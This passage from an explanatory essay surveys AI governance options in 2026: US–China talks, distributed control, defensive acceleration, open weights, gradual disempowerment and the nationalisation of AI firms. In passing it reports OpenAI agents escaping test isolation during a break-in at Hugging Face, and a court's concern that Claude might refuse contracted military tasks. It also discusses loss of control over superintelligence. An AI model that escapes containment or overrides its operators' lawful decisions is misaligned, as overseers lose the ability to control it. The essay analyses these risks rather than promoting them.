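Other parts of the comparison make agreement on AI look easier. In 1946 only one side had the bomb, so an agreement required that side to disarm. Today both countries have advanced AI and neither has superintelligence, so a halt would require both to refrain from building it. They could also take small steps at the same time, for example by each opening one data centre to inspectors. Finally, developers could lose control of an advanced AI, which wasn't a risk with the atomic bomb. A government that takes this risk seriously has a reason to hold back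 even if it completely distrusts its rival.

But AI is harder to control in some ways. Governments owned almost all nuclear technology in 1946, whereas private companies now earn billions from AI and millions of people depend on it. Physicists also knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but nobody knows how much compute would produce superintelligence.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most kinds of nuclear test in 1963, 17 years after the Baruch Plan was proposed and after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them. The plan's failure is therefore better evidence that agreement between rivals can take many years and a bad scare than that they can never agree. People who expect superintelligence soon don't think there is that much time.

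### Calls to slow down in 2026

AI developers have begun to ask for restraint. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to hosting such evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right".

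Accepting evaluators is the part of the proposal that would require the least sacrifice from companies. Evaluators could discover that a company was being reckless, but their presence alone wouldn't slow it down. Coordinating the pace of development would require more sacrifice, and no company can do that by itself. OpenAI's pauses this year followed its own incidents and didn't depend on what its competitors did.

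ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied the industry did not need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own model over safety concerns. In a November essay, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he urged researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and went much further, calling for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence.

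### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and China have started with information about AI incidents. They held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, led it. Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and continue the dialogue. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

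The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think it was under attack. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked what would count as an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. Very different people would be needed to handle a stolen model and a stock-market crash.

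These questions were likely to be on the agenda for the November talks between China and the United States, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary expected the two sides to discuss how to define a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information. It also called for consequences for failing to report, which would go considerably further than a hotline.

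Bessent had a somewhat different list. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared practices could grow into common safety rules, though neither side would have to follow them yet. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

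Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never take major military action autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would be a shared safety rule, but a weak one. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Inspectors would struggle to verify it anyway, because a drone that waits for a human order can look identical to one that doesn't.

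The follow-up dialogue was due on 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published an account of it, so it isn't clear whether the meeting went ahead or settled what counts as an incident.

The United States and China are still competing over AI. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Trump said both leaders wanted regulations, but he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

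The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, as saying that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more comfortable with such talks. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. That seems right for now, because the two governments have so far accepted only steps that barely affect their positions in the race. A better sign would be a step that held both of them back and that each could check, such as letting the other's experts test a model before its release. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

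## Would it be safer to spread control of AI widely?

Agreements between the United States and China so far leave powerful AI with a few companies and the two governments that oversee them. Supporters of distributed control want many more people and countries to have a share, so that safety doesn't depend on those two governments trusting each other. But "distributed control" can mean at least four things, and a world can have one of them with little of the others.

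| Meaning | A world that has it, with little of the others | Who could still have too much power |
|---|---|---|
| Several competing developers | Five companies in one country keep their models closed | That country's government |
| Openly available models | One company trains the only frontier model and publishes it | The company, which decides what the next model will be like |
| A balance of power among states | Two dictatorships each run a secret project | Each government, over its own people |
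| Institutional checks on whoever holds the AI | One international project needs its members' consent to act | The project, if the checks fail |

Ramez Naam (2026) says in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that concentration of power is the greatest risk from AI. He considers several competing closed developers much safer than a single one, and says open models reduce the danger of monopoly further. But open models spread capability more evenly than they spread power. If everyone can download the same model, a country with five times as many chips can still run five times as many copies of it.

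### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, argues that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead to the right direction. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they harm. Bostrom had recommended something similar, "differential technological development", in 2002. Buterin adds the condition that the protection mustn't give more power to a central authority.

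Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, criticises supporters of decentralised AI who neglect defence, because he argues that the world they want would be unstable. His main premise is that easy defence favours freedom. In societies that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, people can share power. Where attack is easy, they fight until the strongest party rules, or until someone offers protection and stays in charge for good.

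He would fund defences against hacking, disease and manipulation, and would also use legal liability. Courts could hold users, providers and developers of AI responsible for the damage it does. They could also hold people responsible if an AI hijacks their equipment to cause a catastrophe, which would give a hospital or a laboratory a strong reason to secure its computers.

Critics replied that superintelligence might be only six years away, leaving too little time to rebuild the world's defences. Buterin found this the most compelling objection and proposed a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies all signed an authorisation every week. Each authorisation would cover every such chip or none, so no army could exempt its own.

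The brake would give those three bodies enormous power, since any one could stop industrial AI by not signing. If each independently failed to sign one week in a hundred, the world's AI data centres would shut down about three times every two years. Buterin calls both liability and the brake stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years.

He has become more supportive of slowing down this year. On 8 November, according to Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, he wrote that building data centres more slowly would probably be good. Better algorithms would let today's data centres do within four years what bigger ones could do in two, and the world could use the delay to prepare for cyberattacks and biological threats.

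Later that month he attacked "Plan C", which the writer Scott Alexander wants to keep as an option (*Against SURA*, 2026). Alexander would prefer a global pause. If that can't be achieved, Plan C is for the AI companies most concerned about safety to stay ahead, pause together for as long as their lead allows, and use the pause to work on alignment with the help of very advanced AI. They would release superintelligence just before a less careful competitor could.

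Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this is much the same as an openly domineering race, since both rely on the "good guys" getting there first. Several companies could each decide they were the good guys and race one another. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he would rather spread defensive tools widely and physically split a model's weights between jurisdictions, so that no single organisation had all of them.

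Buterin is right about the incentive to race, but Alexander's plan is for a world where the race continues anyway. A lead of a few months might be long enough for some alignment research, but it is far too short to improve the ventilation in the world's buildings and replace its insecure software. If superintelligence is very close, defensive acceleration needs a pause at least as much as Alexander's preferred plan does. Buterin claims only "medium confidence" in his own views.

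### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University recommend similar policies for a different reason. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful applications, and getting organisations to adopt them. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect hospitals and banks to adopt AI slowly too, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators oversee them.

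On this view, there will be time to correct mistakes, and people can remain in charge, with more of their work spent supervising AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superior intelligence automatically brings power over the world, so they reject the idea that one project might soon build something nobody else could resist, which is the premise that makes the other visions urgent.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to restrict who can build or obtain capable models. Such restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they leave everyone dependent on a few companies, so one failure can affect the whole world. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient. For example, a model can't distinguish a salesman's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so they would put much of the protection in email filters and browsers instead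 of in the model. They also support better incident reporting and more research on how people use AI.

Higher test scores don't refute this view, because it concerns how slowly AI spreads through society. Narayanan and Kapoor stressed this in a September 2025 guide to the essay, along with the point that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. A fairer test is how quickly organisations hand over important work to AI. Anthropic has handed research tasks to Claude extremely fast this year, but one would expect adoption to be fastest at an AI company whose work is largely code.

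The July break-in at Hugging Face fits the essay's argument less well, because the essay relies on ordinary safeguards such as isolating a system during tests, and OpenAI's agents escaped that isolation. A supporter could reply that people found the problem, published reports and changed their procedures, as they do after a plane crash, but this approach works only as long as the accidents are survivable.

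### Can defence keep up with hackers?

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws, and refused to release it publicly. But the capability didn't stay rare for long. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, comparable to Mythos. The company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

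Defenders have some natural advantages. They can search their own code before releasing it, and one correction can protect every user. But an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the defender has an independent 99 per cent chance of fixing each one, and an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding each flaw that remains. The attacker then has a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the defender's chance of fixing each flaw is 99.9 per cent, the attacker's chance falls to 5 per cent.

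This calculation assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI, they will tend to find the same ones, and a defender who searches first will fix most of the flaws the attacker would have found. Wide access to AI can therefore favour defence if defenders get it early and use it.

Not all defenders can afford to find flaws with AI. Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that Mythos found more flaws the more money testers spent on running it. A defender may therefore have to outspend the attackers. Users of popular open-source software can share this cost, while a water company with an unusual control system has to pay alone. AI also helps some defenders more than others. Schneier (2026) writes that AI performs best on code resembling its training data, such as major browsers, and that models which catch nearly every real flaw also report convincing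 but imaginary ones in correct code. Small organisations don't have the experts to tell the difference.

In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2026) doesn't expect AI hacking to give attackers a permanent advantage, since AI can find, verify and patch some flaws automatically. Buterin agrees, and said in September that he was betting about 90 per cent of his wealth that AI would end up favouring the defenders of cryptocurrency systems, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*.

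Spreading control of AI widely looks riskier over the next few years than in the long run. GLM-5.3 has already turned fixes for Firefox into attacks before users received the fixes, and many machines get updates late or never. Some changes also have to happen almost everywhere at once. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that, after recent advances in cryptography, the US government and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. He takes this as a warning that AI will gain abilities nobody planned for, and thinks the consequences could be terrifying if closed American models didn't have a large lead.

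So defence can probably keep up for important software that somebody maintains, but only after a dangerous transition. This supports Buterin's request for more time better than it supports publishing every new model immediately.

### Can defence keep up with biological weapons?

Protecting eight billion people from a new virus takes much longer than sending a security update to computers. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators didn't authorise it until eleven months later, and most of the world waited even longer.

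Buterin's answer relies more on making it hard for any virus to spread than on vaccines. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which sewage monitoring gives early warning, buildings filter their air, and pocket devices detect the virus in a single breath. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when their device prompts them and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out within two months.

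The idea makes sense, but whether it works depends on how contagious the disease is. Suppose each patient would normally infect three others. If filtering halves transmission, and 60 per cent of people then cut their transmission by 60 per cent, each patient infects 0.96 others and the outbreak shrinks. If each patient would infect six others, the same measures only reduce the figure to 1.92, and the disease keeps spreading. An attacker who can design a virus can try to make it that contagious, or choose something that doesn't travel through the air.

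Attackers face obstacles too, because they need laboratory skills, equipment and genetic material, and instructions from an AI model supply only part of that. Barnett and Scher say that monitoring DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order, could reduce some biological risks at a small cost. But such controls depend on regulators who can make every supplier comply, so using them makes defence less decentralised.

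The premise that defence can keep up is therefore much weaker for biology than for hacking. This weakness is the basis of Barnett and Scher's main objection to defensive acceleration. The strategy assumes that dangerous AI eventually reaches terrorists, some of whom are willing to die and so can't be deterred. Defence then has to succeed against every kind of catastrophic attack. If there are five kinds, and defences against each have an independent 90 per cent chance of being good enough, the chance that all five hold is 59 per cent.

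Barnett and Scher accept that better defences could still prevent some disasters, but they object to relying on defence alone. Buterin's emergency brake suggests that he doesn't want to rely on defence alone either.

### What if one person could destroy a city?

Nick Bostrom gave the general version of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. If one person in ten million wanted to use one, there would be about 800 such people, and police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss about eight.

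Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make civilisation's devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, no global authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people have very varied motives. Two of the remedies he considers are extremely effective policing and global governance. His example of such policing is a "freedom tag", a device that everyone wears and that continuously uploads sound and video for machines to inspect. He doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true.

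Buterin responds to the freedom tag by arguing that the central authority is often the source of the danger. He notes that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He thinks militaries are the most likely to create a disastrous superintelligence, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

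This is a strong argument against trusting a single overseer, but it doesn't show that a world without one would survive cheap weapons of mass destruction. If such weapons can be built, the world may have to choose between disaster and surveillance extensive enough to support a permanent dictatorship. Barnett and Scher suggest that AI could watch for dangerous activity and then erase its own memory, which would protect people's privacy as long as nobody secretly changed the system's instructions.

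Better defences could also change what counts as a black ball. A virus that would end civilisation today might be a minor problem in the world Buterin imagines for 2042. Supporters and critics of distributed control therefore share a reason to invest in defence first.

The same can't be said of a superintelligence that escapes control, since it might defeat any defence people had built beforehand. Naam wants developers to use one another's AI systems to check each other's models, which would help if the systems had different faults. He says he would reconsider his preference for many AIs if he believed, as Barnett and Scher do, that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

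### Should developers publish their best models?

Open weights let people study a model, adapt it to their own language and use it without sending their data to its developer. No company can raise the price or cut off a customer it dislikes. Defenders who can't afford a closed model, or are refused access to one, can still use AI to check their systems.

The main argument against publishing a dangerous model is that publication can't be reversed. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* illustrates this with a fictional company that releases an open model with safeguards meant to survive retraining. Outsiders break the safeguards within months without making the model less capable. Automated attacks then overwhelm shops and local governments, and states ban the open publication of large models. Small businesses end up paying closed AI companies for protection, so an attempt to spread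 power makes people more dependent on a few suppliers. In another ending in the same collection, a handful of firms are so dominant that governments can't challenge them, which open models are supposed to prevent.

The danger added by publishing a model depends on what attackers already have. Publishing changes little if they can get an equally capable model elsewhere, but publishing the best model in the world gives them an ability that defenders haven't prepared for. Open models currently trail closed ones by some months, and a developer that chose to wait could use that time to let defenders prepare before the release.

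iProUP reports that the Chinese company Moonshot deliberately left advanced offensive hacking skills out of the training data for Kimi 3.1. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of such skills, against an average of 76 per cent for the leading closed American models. Buterin supports Moonshot's choice. He thinks limiting what AI can be used for is far less harmful than limiting who can use it, which could make people second- or third-class citizens in their access to AI because of their nationality or credentials.

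Leaving dangerous skills out of open models works better for biology than for hacking, because very few people have a good reason to make a virus more contagious, whereas every programmer has a good reason to look for security flaws. An open model that can't attack software will also be worse at testing software's defences, so people who need that help must still go to a company with a closed model. Somebody with enough money and expertise could also train the missing skills back in.

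### Losing influence without a takeover

Most arguments for distributing AI assume that the threat is somebody seizing control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose their influence even if nobody seizes control. Economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people care to repeat them.

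If AI does more of the work that institutions now rely on people to do, institutions will have less reason to take account of what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies could ignore a general strike. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil-funded states, which depend less on their citizens' taxes. People's losses of influence can also reinforce each other, for example when companies that no longer employ many people use their money to change laws and media coverage.

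Spreading AI among many companies doesn't prevent people from handing decisions over to it, and could speed this up. If a thousand firms compete and one insists that people make its important decisions, the other 999 may be faster and cheaper. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz quotes roon, an OpenAI employee, who says that organisations drift towards handing more of themselves over to AI, whatever their original goal. States face the same pressure, because a military that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

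Even if people told their AI systems to protect human interests, and every system did what its owner wanted, people could still lose out because the owners compete. Each owner may want people in general to keep their jobs and influence, but still replace its own staff to avoid bankruptcy. People could vote for rules against this, but only while their votes still affect what governments do.

Some kinds of dispersion would help more than others. Wide ownership of AI companies would give people an income when their labour was no longer needed, though shareholders are easier to ignore than striking workers. Institutional checks seem more promising. Norway was a stable democracy before it discovered its large oil reserves in 1969, and oil hasn't made its government indifferent to voters. By analogy, countries would do best to strengthen courts, elections and public ownership before AI replaces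 most workers. They might also need to agree on limits so that countries that kept people involved wouldn't fall behind.

### What could middle powers gain?

Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, that Europe would have little say if AGI arrived soon. European companies' models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, and Europe hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Negele and colleagues warn that the EU could have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and marginalisation.

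Even a larger coalition would have little compute. On Segal's figures for May 2025, all countries other than the United States and China together had only a tenth of the world's GPU cluster performance, less than China alone. But China has stayed within about half a year of the American frontier with a modest share, so a coalition that pooled its chips and researchers might stay about a year behind. It would first have to take much of that compute from its current users and agree on who runs the project.

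Such a project would be useful insurance, even though it wouldn't win a race. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a dispute over tax or regulation. A country with its own year-old model would be much harder to blackmail, unless AI were improving so fast that a year made the model obsolete.

Bargaining power is less reliable than it looks. Europe's best-known lever is ASML's chip-making machines. Refusing to sell them would slow future production, but the chips already in data centres would keep working for years. ASML also relies on American components, so Washington could retaliate. Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe's main levers provide limited influence. Europe might gain more by offering cooperation than by threatening to withhold it. In return, it could ask for votes in an international project or custody of part of a model's weights.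 If the model couldn't run without that part, Europe could veto its use without having trained a model itself.

Open models are the cheapest option. A government can run one on its own servers, and nobody can take it away. However, many of the best ones are Chinese, their developers could stop publishing new versions, and a model may have faults that its users can't find. Segal writes that middle powers also hope that using AI throughout their economies will matter as much as inventing it. For that they need chips to run models, but far fewer than they would need to train the world's best models.

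If a smaller country started its own frontier AI project, it would add a competitor to the race and make it harder for every developer to be careful about safety. Smaller countries could gain more independence without that drawback by buying compute to run existing models, securing their hospitals and power grids, and training inspectors who could verify compliance with an agreement.

Negele and colleagues recommend that the president of the European Commission order a report on preparing for AGI, rather than choosing a strategy for Europe themselves. They think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Data centres and their power supplies take years to build, so if the early dates are right, there may not be time to carry out some of the report's options.

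## Should companies or governments run AI development, and in how many projects?

A country with its own AI developers has to decide who controls them and how many there should be. These choices are separate, which gives four possible arrangements, since either companies or the government could run one project or several. People often make both choices at once, because those who want a national project usually picture the government merging the leading companies and taking charge.

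| | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in control | Private monopoly: one company gets so far ahead that no other developer matters | Several private firms: they compete under whatever rules the government sets, roughly as in the United States today |
| Government in control | One national project: officials direct a single effort, as with the atomic bomb | Several state-backed projects: the government pays for rival laboratories and decides what they work on |

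The United States government has owned competing projects before. In 1952 it set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory, Livermore, partly to compete with Los Alamos. The government kept control of the bombs, and each laboratory had experts who could find mistakes in the other's designs.

The United States has also lived with a private monopoly, AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones until 1984. Regulators could control AT&T's prices because running telephones didn't make the company stronger than the state, but powerful AI might give a company that much power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government, if AI then improves fast enough. If a company owned that project, its unelected chief executive might be the most powerful person in the world.

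### From promises to nationalisation

A government can take control of AI development by degrees. It can accept voluntary commitments from developers, require audits or licences, form partnerships with them, or nationalise them. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize AI companies outright. He says nationalisation usually begins with smaller steps, such as equity stakes, subsidies and national-security vetoes, and that by this definition it has already begun.

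Officially, the Trump administration relies on companies' promises. In late September, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI). Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The companies promised strong internal controls on their AI, teams to run those controls, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*.

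On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to have its internal team and its auditor by the end of this year, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have the committees meet by then.

An auditor has a reason to be lenient with a company that hires it. Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts, earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, where they should see more than a visiting auditor would. But a company that invites evaluators in can ask them to leave, or stop them from publishing what they find.

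A law can make such checks compulsory. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. The law he signed in 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company that earns billions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims.

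Under licensing, a developer would need permission to train or release a powerful model. The United States has no such system, but this year its government sometimes acted as if it did. In a June executive order, the administration asked companies to submit their most powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, the administration also ordered Anthropic to block all access to its Mythos and Fable models, and later let the company restore it. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited an early release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

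These interventions may have been sensible, but a licensing law would be fairer. It would specify what companies had to prove, set a deadline for officials, and let a court review a refusal. When officials decide case by case, a company can't easily tell whether they object to its model or to its politics.

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that could recommend clearer rules. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* says that it reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, and that it has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that it coordinates federal agencies and isn't a research laboratory. The Force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *Exclusive: White House’s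 AI task force gets to work*, so the report should be due in February. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force has told AI companies to report incidents.

Jay Clayton, Trump's AI czar, seems unlikely to ask for much new law. He has rejected a pause and said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Justice Department also now has a task force that will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Lawsuits work well for ordinary damage, but they come after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

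Clayton's model is aviation, where he says the government promoted the industry and safety at the same time. The comparison is a better argument for licensing than for voluntary promises, because federal law has required certificates for aircraft and pilots since 1926. It also suggests that one body shouldn't both promote an industry and oversee its safety. Congress removed promoting aviation from the Federal Aviation Administration's mission in 1996, after an airliner crash in Florida killed 110 people.

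### Partnership and public ownership

In a public–private partnership, the government supplies resources such as money, chips, electricity or security, and gets some influence in return. The best-known American proposal came from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme.

Despite the name, the commission described a programme closer to a partnership than nationalisation. It wanted Congress to authorise and fund long-term contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Defense Department to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, so manufacturers would have to fill those orders first. The companies could have stayed private and kept competing. The original Manhattan Project used companies too, but the government owned the plants and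 an army general was in charge.

Partial public ownership has unusually broad support. In June, Trump said he liked the idea of making the public a partner in the AI companies, a position close to that of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Sam Altman has suggested that OpenAI give the government a 5 per cent stake if its main competitors do the same. Engadget says the talks are at a very early stage and Congress would have to approve any deal.

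A 5 per cent stake would give the public some of the profits but very little control. It would also give the government a financial reason to regulate the companies less strictly. Trump says that the 10 per cent stake his administration took in the chipmaker Intel has grown from $8.9 billion to more than $60 billion. A safety rule that cut the value of such a holding by a third would cost the Treasury $20 billion. Kalash warns about governments that are shareholder, customer and regulator at once, and recommends a separate public fund with limited voting rights.

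Some people want full nationalization. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and thinks oligarchs shouldn't own it. Altman said in March that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he didn't think this very likely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes nationalization, pointing out that people call for sweeping political control in every major technological revolution. That history is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't settle the matter, because governments took control of nuclear weapons and few people wish they hadn't.

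An American president would struggle to nationalise AI companies without Congress's approval. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so on his own. The constitution also requires the government to pay owners fairly, which would be very expensive because AI companies are valued so highly.

Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders suggest a cheaper form of nationalisation, in which the United States would consider taking over OpenAI and Anthropic if they turn out not to be financially viable, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. They think the laboratories would still be valuable to the public, even if cheap Chinese models and the cost of constantly replacing their own models had ruined them as businesses. But the companies might never fail, and they would be least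 likely to fail if their AI became very powerful.

### What changes with more government control?

Each degree of control has a typical effect on security, accountability and speed, although a lot depends on how well the government runs it.

| Degree of control | Security against theft | Accountability | Speed | Military use | Whose abuse is hardest to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Whatever each company pays for | Mainly to investors and customers | Fast | On terms the company accepts | The owners' |
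| Mandatory audits | Better, if auditors test it | Outsiders can discover broken rules | Slightly slower | As above | The owners', though they risk discovery |
| Licensing | A condition of the licence | A regulator can refuse, and courts can overrule it | Slower before each release | As above, unless the licence demands more | Neither side's, if regulators and courts are independent |
| Public–private partnership | The government can help | Unclear, because both sides share decisions | Possibly faster, with public money | Part of the bargain | Owners and officials acting together |
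| Nationalisation | The state's best protection | To elected leaders, and to voters if they know enough | Fast with pooled resources, slow with heavy bureaucracy | On the government's orders | The officials' |

Security is the best argument for government involvement. A private company would struggle to keep out a foreign intelligence service without help, and governments have counter-intelligence officers, secure buildings and the legal power to vet staff. But governments also lose secrets. The US National Security Agency lost some of its hacking tools, and in 2017 criminals used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

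Government control can either strengthen or weaken accountability. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, which favours public control. But a secret national project might tell legislators less than a company now has to tell its regulators and shareholders. Licensing has an advantage here because different organisations build and approve the AI, so each has some reason to expose the other's failures.

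A government could also provide much of the security without owning anything, for example by vetting companies' staff and testing their defences. The case for nationalisation is therefore strongest if companies will cut corners regardless of the law, or if AI is too dangerous for anyone to sell.

### Who decides how an army uses AI?

A private company that supplies a military technology and keeps some control over its use can come into conflict with the government, as Anthropic did with the US Defense Department this year. The department began using Claude in March 2025. That September it insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful uses". In its court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

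In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using the company's technology in their work for the department. It did this under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, finding that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority said the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and covered by the contract, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. They accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but thought the law concerned only its actions. The dissenting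 judge argued that openly enforcing restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

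The government has a good argument that elected leaders, rather than a supplier, should decide how a democracy fights. An army can't rely on a weapon that its manufacturer might change during a war. But "lawful" may be too weak a limit when technology changes this fast. Legislators wrote most surveillance law when no agency had enough staff to read everyone's messages, and AI could make that possible even if the law stayed the same.

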